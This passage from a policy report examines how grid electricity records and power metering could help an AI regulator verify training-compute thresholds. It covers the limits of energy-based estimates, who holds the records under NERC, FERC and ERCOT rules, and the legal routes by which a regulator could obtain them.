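Suppose a regulator knows that a site is training a model and wants to know whether the run exceeds the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The answer depends heavily on utilization. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The range is narrower for training, where values around 50 percent are common. If utilization is between 30 and 50 percent, the 50 MW example gives between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a decent estimate, but the regulator still could not tell whether the run exceeds the threshold.

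Electricity records are better suited to ruling out a training run of a given size than to proving that one took place. A 50 MW site with H100s could not perform 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, even at full utilization. A regulator who knew the chip type and had checked for unmetered generators could use the site's electricity record to reject a claim that it had.

An operator who wants to hide work makes the estimate much worse. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared work a power meter could miss. The energy that a chip uses for the same declared operation varies with the data, between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in their measurements on Nvidia A100s. A verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so an operator whose work costs less can spend the difference on something else:

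hidden operations ≤ [(*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) × declared operations + *S*] / *r*ₕ

Here *r*ₕᵢ and *r*ₗₒ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *r*ₕ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and *S* is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

In theory, an operator could hide up to 1.16 times the most work the chip could have done in its declared number format, if every uncertainty favored the operator at once. In actual tests, the hidden work equaled 41 percent of the chip's capacity. Extra checks and assumptions, such as rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware at a known clock speed, lowered the theoretical ceiling to 5.9 percent, but no method for verifying the clock speed is ready for use.

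These figures apply to single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues offer no equivalent for a whole facility. A campus meter also measures the varying amounts of energy used for cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Baker and colleagues likewise note that measuring an entire data center takes only a few standard meters, but each additional kind of equipment behind them adds to the error.

### Power in proposals to verify AI rules

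Researchers were discussing how to verify limits on AI training well before NERC proposed to register data centers. In an early and influential 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed relying mainly on chips that would log their own activity. Researchers later became interested in power meters because these can be installed outside equipment that the operator controls.

The proposals use electricity data in two ways, the first of which is to search for unknown sites. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring power consumption for this purpose, usually alongside satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this method to become less effective quickly as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, so its utility would notice a large customer but might not know it is an AI site. A site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kW, which is similar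 to the load of a mid-sized commercial building, and there are millions of those.

The other use is compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues call it. An operator declares all the work its chips have done, the verifier checks samples of it, and meters help establish how many hours the chips were active. If the verified work accounts for nearly all those hours, too few remain for a large secret run. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same approach and judge it difficult, partly because rerunning samples requires computers that both sides trust.

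Both of those reports date from 2025 and largely left the relationship between power and computing to future research. The 2026 experiments have answered some of the open questions. They support using power to recognize training, at least when it is measured close to the chip, but they suggest that energy alone is an unreliable way to count operations when the operator may be cheating.

Grid records also differ from the meters in these proposals in who controls the equipment. Compute accounting assumes that the verifier owns the meter or has at least secured it against tampering, but under CLO-003, a data center that owns its main transformer would make the most detailed recordings of its own power.

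## Who holds the records, and how an AI regulator could obtain them

Many organizations would hold records on a large data center. The owner keeps the most detailed ones, the utility and the grid operator get what they need to run the network, and federal bodies get mostly summaries. An AI regulator would have to know which one to ask for a given record, and each works under different confidentiality rules.

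### Where each record goes

Under the August drafts that Meier summarized, the 300 MW campus near Abilene would send its planning data to its utility, as transmission planner, and to ERCOT, as planning coordinator. It would send its operating data to the company that runs the local network and to ERCOT, both of which would have to pass it on to others that need it. Meier mentions no automatic transfer to Texas RE, NERC or FERC.

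Texas RE would audit the campus, but an auditor can check that a company sent its data without studying the data. For example, under a former requirement that FERC described in 2021, power plant owners had to send their equipment ratings to grid bodies on an agreed schedule. A dated electronic message was enough to prove that they had done so, and they had to keep it for three calendar years. If NERC's computing standards use similar wording, Texas RE might check the campus's email without opening the attached model. FERC would see even less, since companies generally submit such records to NERC or the body that enforces compliance, or keep them for that body's audits.

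| Record | Original holder | Who routinely receives the raw data | What other bodies see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning data, CLO-001 (pending) | Site owner | Transmission planner, planning coordinator | Regional entity: proof of compliance. NERC and FERC: nothing unless they ask |
| Operating data, CLO-002 (pending) | Site owner or operator | Transmission operator, balancing authority, reliability coordinator | Regional entity: proof of compliance. NERC and FERC: nothing unless they ask |
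| Fault and dynamic recordings, CLO-003 (pending) | Owner of the main transformer | Nobody | Grid bodies: recordings they request. Regional entity: proof of compliance |
| Live readings in Texas | Transmission company | ERCOT | PUCT, FERC, NERC and Texas RE: data they request |
| Recorder files in Texas | Utility | Nobody | ERCOT: files it requests |
| Ride-through failure report in Texas | Customer | ERCOT, once it has asked for a report | PUCT: reports it requests |
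| Answers to NERC's alerts | Utilities | NERC | FERC: an aggregated report |

NERC could centralize some of these records, because Section 1600 of its Rules of Procedure lets it demand data from registered companies without writing a new standard. ReliabilityFirst's *Section 1600 Data Requests* lists the existing collections, which cover generation, transmission, protection systems and geomagnetic disturbances. Once computing companies are on the registry, NERC could send them all the same questionnaire, as long as the answers served reliability. NERC would then hold the first national dataset on large computing sites that came from their owners.

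### What the public registry would show

NERC publishes its list of registered companies, with each company's name, registration number, region and functions. It would probably publish the names of Computational Load Owners and Operators in the same way, since registration is meant to identify who is responsible. Nothing public suggests that NERC plans to treat them differently.

The list names companies, not their individual sites, and gives no addresses or megawatts, so a company with one 60 MW site would look the same as a company with ten campuses. Owners of solar and wind farms often register a separate subsidiary for each project, and data center owners may do the same. The number of entries would then be closer to the number of sites, but many of the names would be unfamiliar.

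The regional entities would have more information. NERC's *Rules of Procedure of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2012) required a registered company to report changes in its ownership or corporate structure that affected its responsibilities. If the current rules keep that duty, a regulator could ask a regional entity who owns a company it doesn't recognize.

### Confidentiality at NERC and FERC

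Section 1500 of NERC's Rules of Procedure binds NERC and the regional entities. It protects confidential business information, critical energy infrastructure information, audit papers and investigative files, among other things. Once a company marks a submission as confidential, NERC may disclose it only with the company's permission, under a legal requirement or through a formal request procedure. An outsider who uses that procedure must show a need for the information, explain its intended use and accept limits on that use. NERC must let the company comment before deciding on the request.

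FERC doesn't need to follow this procedure, because section 215 of the Federal Power Act entitles it to reliability information about American companies. Under section 1500, the authorities that oversee grid reliability in Canada and Mexico get similar treatment. An American AI regulator fits neither description, so NERC would probably treat it like any other outsider unless a statute required otherwise.

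FERC can itself demand data from grid users, but its regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization*, limit this to "such information as is necessary to implement section 215". That easily covers a site's location and the settings of its power supplies, but almost certainly not the name of the AI model a tenant is training.

Violations are the main exception to secrecy. When a company breaks a standard, NERC must promptly report the company's name, the standard and the date to FERC. The report stays nonpublic until NERC files a notice of penalty or the company admits the violation or settles. The public could learn, perhaps a year or more later, that a named data center company had failed to update its planning data. FERC normally keeps cases involving cybersecurity incidents secret. According to NRECA's *Filing FERC NERC Notices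 of Penalty*, three utility associations have opposed requests to publish details withheld in cybersecurity penalty cases, arguing that disclosure would endanger the grid.

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request FERC's records, but it does not apply to NERC, a private corporation. FERC can refuse to release trade secrets, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information and Requests* sets separate procedures for privileged documents and for critical infrastructure information. In 2015, Congress strengthened protection for critical infrastructure information by exempting from public disclosure any information that FERC or the Department of Energy designates as critical. These rules restrict public release much more than sharing within the government. An employee of another federal agency can obtain critical infrastructure information from FERC's staff by signing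 an agreement on how to handle it.

### Confidentiality in Texas

ERCOT is the most important holder of records for a regulator interested in Texas. Its market rules (ERCOT 2026, version of August 1, 2026) treat measured electricity use as "Protected Information" if it can be traced to a particular customer. They also protect information that utilities and other market participants compile about a customer, including its expected patterns of use and the facilities that serve it.

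Customers' data stays confidential for longer than power plants' data. Under ERCOT's rules, most information about a plant's status loses protection 60 days after the day it describes, and details of many outages lose it after three days. An electricity retailer's total load is protected for 180 days. Protection has no expiry date for measured load that can be identified with one customer, so the campus's consumption in 2027 could still be confidential in 2037.

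The confidentiality rules have a small gap, because data in load flow cases (the network models engineers use for steady-state studies) are not Protected Information, even when they include an individual load's estimated peak demand. A regulator might therefore find an estimate of, say, 300 MW at a particular point on the network without having to overcome a claim of customer confidentiality. ERCOT separately restricts precise coordinates and information about faults that could cause cascading outages.

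Who receives the information determines how ERCOT must handle it:

- The PUCT can get protected data without ERCOT notifying the company that supplied it. ERCOT explained in 2025 that this is efficient because the PUCT needs the data for its work.
- FERC, NERC and Texas RE can get data that they request under section 215. ERCOT may give notice by posting the categories it discloses on its website.
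- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, can get data for an investigation or regulatory inquiry. ERCOT gives the supplier no notice but asks the CFTC to keep the data confidential.
- Most other authorities need a law or an order that compels disclosure. ERCOT must then notify the supplier, assert confidentiality and, if it faces an order, seek a protective order before it hands anything over.

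The CFTC's place on this list is a useful precedent. The CFTC is not responsible for grid reliability, but ERCOT's rules give it a separate way to obtain records because federal law empowers it to investigate markets that include electricity. ERCOT could add an AI regulator in the same way, with the PUCT's approval, but the change would be of little use unless the regulator had a comparable legal power to request records.

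The notice goes to whoever disclosed the data to ERCOT. A data center that only buys power usually sends its data through its utility, so the utility would receive the notice and have to decide whether to warn the data center. The data center would want its connection agreement to require that warning.

ERCOT may also share protected data with a research partner that does work for it, signs a confidentiality agreement and does not participate in the market. This could help settle whether a training run is visible in recordings from a real substation, a question researchers have so far studied only in simulation. The answer would also be useful to ERCOT, because oscillating loads can disturb the grid. Such a study would need no new law, and ERCOT could publish the error rates without identifying any site.

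Members of the public can request documents under ERCOT's *Information Request Policy*, but ERCOT can refuse if an exception applies or the request is unduly burdensome. The PUCT can then decide whether the information is confidential. Under a rule in the Texas Administrative Code, PUCT staff can also seek to release protected information on their own initiative. The PUCT settles any dispute in a contested case, a formal proceeding in which its staff, ERCOT and the company that provided the information can all argue their side.

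### FERC's access to NERC's databases

FERC and the electricity industry argued about the reuse of grid data a decade ago. In September 2015 FERC proposed to give its staff continuous access to three NERC databases on transmission outages, power plant outages and misoperations of protection systems. FERC had relied mostly on NERC's summaries. One database held 10,787 transmission events from 2012 to 2014, and another covered more than 5,000 generating units. FERC adopted the rule, Order No. 824, in June 2016 and answered its critics in *Availability of Certain North American Electric Reliability Corporation Databases to the Commission* (2016).

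Only four commenters supported the proposal or did not oppose it. NERC and the industry's trade associations led the opposition, and several of their arguments would apply with little change to an AI regulator:

- Companies would share less with NERC voluntarily if they expected a government agency to read it.
- Raw data would mislead people who lacked the engineers' knowledge of its context.
- Every additional holder would increase the risk of leaks, through hacking or something as ordinary as a lost laptop.
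- FERC might use the data for economic policy or enforcement instead of reliability.

FERC agreed to limit its access to facilities in the United States and to data that companies must provide, excluding anything they gave NERC voluntarily. It kept the data nonpublic. It also delayed the rule until it had completed new protections for sensitive information, which it did in *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* in November 2016, fourteen months after it first proposed the data access rule.

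FERC refused to accept the anonymized data that NERC had offered to provide within 90 days. Hiding every field that could identify a company would have removed facility names and locations, the equipment involved and event descriptions. Without those details, FERC could not have found problems in a particular area or matched the databases with other records. An AI regulator would have an even stronger reason to refuse anonymized data, because it mainly needs to know which company is doing what at which site.

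Some commenters also asked FERC to promise to use the data only for the purposes it had stated. FERC said it intended to use the data to assess reliability and the need for new standards, but that it was "not precluded from using the accessed data for other statutory purposes".

That sentence is of limited help to an AI regulator. It is most naturally read as covering FERC's own duties under the statutes it administers, such as policing electricity markets, and those duties do not include AI oversight. But the order does establish that an agency can obtain data for one purpose and openly reserve the option of using them for another, over the objections of almost everyone who supplies them.

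The rule does not cover the new records either, because it applies only to the three named databases and their successors, and a NERC database on computing sites would be neither. Meier expects a standard that would require computing sites to report protection misoperations. If NERC put those reports into its existing misoperations database, FERC's staff could read them immediately.

### Six routes to an AI regulator

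No official body appears to have proposed giving grid records to an AI regulator. FERC (2026) ordered NERC to write standards that address risks to reliability, and ERCOT also justifies its rules on reliability grounds. The routes below are therefore only possibilities, under either existing law or laws that could be passed.

| Route | Who would hold the data | What law would have to change | What the regulator would get |
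|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | NERC | None, once FERC approves the criteria | Names, functions and regions |
| Case-by-case requests | The original holder, with copies for the regulator | The regulator's own statute, if it lacks power to demand records | Detailed records of a few sites |
| Agreement with FERC | FERC and the regulator | None for data FERC already has and may share | Mostly summaries |
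| Transfer statute | Grid bodies and the regulator | A new federal law | Selected records on every registered site |
| Duty on AI developers | The regulator | A new federal or state law | Models, computation and sites |
| Statistical survey | Energy Information Administration | Possibly none, depending on its promise of confidentiality | Energy use and perhaps purpose |

Case-by-case requests suit a regulator that already suspects a particular company, but they may take too long. Grid recordings may be deleted after 20 days, and ERCOT would have to notify the supplier and seek a protective order before releasing data. A regulator that learned of a suspicious run a month after it ended would find the planning data and billing records, but perhaps not the recordings. It would need the power to order a utility to preserve data before any dispute over disclosure began.

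An agreement between agencies is the easiest way to share what FERC already has. The Paperwork Reduction Act lets one federal agency give another the information it has collected, if no other law forbids it, and the penalties for unlawful disclosure then also apply to the receiving agency. But an agreement cannot expand FERC's powers. FERC could not demand a site's workload data from NERC only because an AI regulator wanted them, since FERC's regulations tie such demands to section 215.

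Agreements can also take years. In 2010 Congress told FERC and the CFTC to agree within 180 days on how to share information. They signed in January 2014, about three years late, although both were established agencies with a common interest in energy markets.

Congress could avoid these problems by passing a statute that requires NERC or the companies to send the AI regulator specified records every year, such as each registered site's location, owner, operator, connected load and declared use. Texas would not have to change its law, because ERCOT's rules already allow disclosures that a law requires. Congress could also decide who may see the data, how long the regulator may keep them and whether it may use them to impose penalties. This is the only route that would give a regulator consistent grid records for the whole country, though it would still miss sites that are too small to register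 or have no grid connection.

A reporting duty on developers would get the information from the people who have it. The executive order that required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations also required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. The initial threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would need 100,000 H100s and draw 150 MW at 1.5 kW per chip, three times NERC's size threshold. With chips on the 2026 trend, it would draw about 23 MW. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

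A direct reporting duty gives the regulator facts that grid records lack, including the developer's name and the amount of computation, but the regulator has to rely on the developer's honesty. Grid records would then be more useful as a check than as a primary source. If a company reported no large cluster in Texas but appeared on the registry there as the operator of a computing site, the regulator could ask it to explain the discrepancy.

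The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, has broad power to collect energy data and has been working on how to measure data centers. Whether an AI regulator could use its survey data depends on what EIA promises respondents about confidentiality. If EIA collects answers for exclusively statistical purposes under the federal law on confidential statistics, nobody may use them to regulate or penalize the company that gave them unless that company consents. If it collects them under its ordinary authority, the Federal Energy Administration Act requires it to give company-level data to other federal agencies that request them for official use. An AI regulator could therefore use a survey as a source only if EIA told respondents at the start that their answers might be used that way.

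The industry has already fought one such survey. In January 2024 EIA obtained emergency approval for a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners. The Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued the next month. EIA then abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was largely about EIA's use of emergency procedures, so a survey with a normal comment period might succeed. But an AI regulator that rushed a survey could lose its data in the same way.

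### The federal AI bills

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. Their reported provisions cover model evaluations, approval before release, inspectors inside AI companies and liability. None deals with electricity data or grid records, though the full texts might include a general power to demand information that would extend to utilities.

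A general power would trigger ERCOT's exception for legally required disclosures, but the regulator would still have to request records from each holder separately. A few lines naming NERC's registry criteria and CLO-001 would accomplish much more. Congress could add them when sponsors reintroduce their bills, since any bill not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

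### Objections to reuse

Grid engineers have the most to lose if companies become less candid. NERC learned about the dip counters in Virginia through a voluntary conversation with the data center industry. A company that expected an AI regulator to read its answers might send a lawyer to the next such call. FERC addressed this concern in 2016 by excluding voluntary data, and an AI regulator could do the same. That would protect voluntary conversations, but companies could still comply with mandatory requests by giving vague answers. A statute could reduce the temptation to be vague by requiring developers to answer direct questions about their workloads and leaving the description of electrical behavior to the engineers.

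Reusing the records for AI oversight could also reduce support in industry ballots for NERC's standards, including the ride-through standard planned for 2027. If data center companies came to see every new reporting duty as AI regulation, they would have a reason to oppose standards they might otherwise accept. FERC can order NERC to write a standard, but it can't make the industry cooperate in drafting it.

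The security objection is strong for some records and weak for others. NERC warned in its comments on FERC's 2015 proposal that detailed outage data could help an attacker find vulnerable parts of the grid. A list of the faults that would disconnect 5,000 MW of data centers would be even more dangerous, but an AI regulator does not need one. The regulator needs to know where a site is, who runs it and roughly how much power it can draw. Anyone with satellite images can already find the largest sites, so a confidential list of them adds little risk if the regulator leaves protection settings and network models with the grid operators.

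Trade secrets raise a harder problem, because the regulator often wants the commercially sensitive facts. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* (2026) says that operators closely guard their infrastructure designs and operational behavior. A competitor who saw a campus's load could estimate how many chips it had and when they came into service. The risk seems manageable for a single federal regulator, because federal officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and agencies that approve drugs or inspect banks handle equally valuable information. The risk grows if the data also go to state agencies and contractors.

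Some companies will object in principle that they gave the data for one purpose and the government is using them for another. FERC's refusal in 2016 to limit itself to its original purposes shows that the worry is realistic. The best reply is for Congress to write the permitted uses into law, openly and before companies file the data. A quiet agreement between agencies to reuse the data would be faster, but it would confirm the companies' suspicion.

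NERC's position as a private body limits how much of this work it could do. FERC's regulations forbid NERC any activity that FERC considers "a significant distraction from, or a conflict of interest with" its reliability duties, and analyzing power data to find AI training runs could easily fall under this ban. NERC also serves Canada, whose companies and regulators have not agreed to help an American agency supervise AI. The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to learn how NERC handles requests. A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by taking only the list of registered companies from NERC and demanding everything else from the companies.
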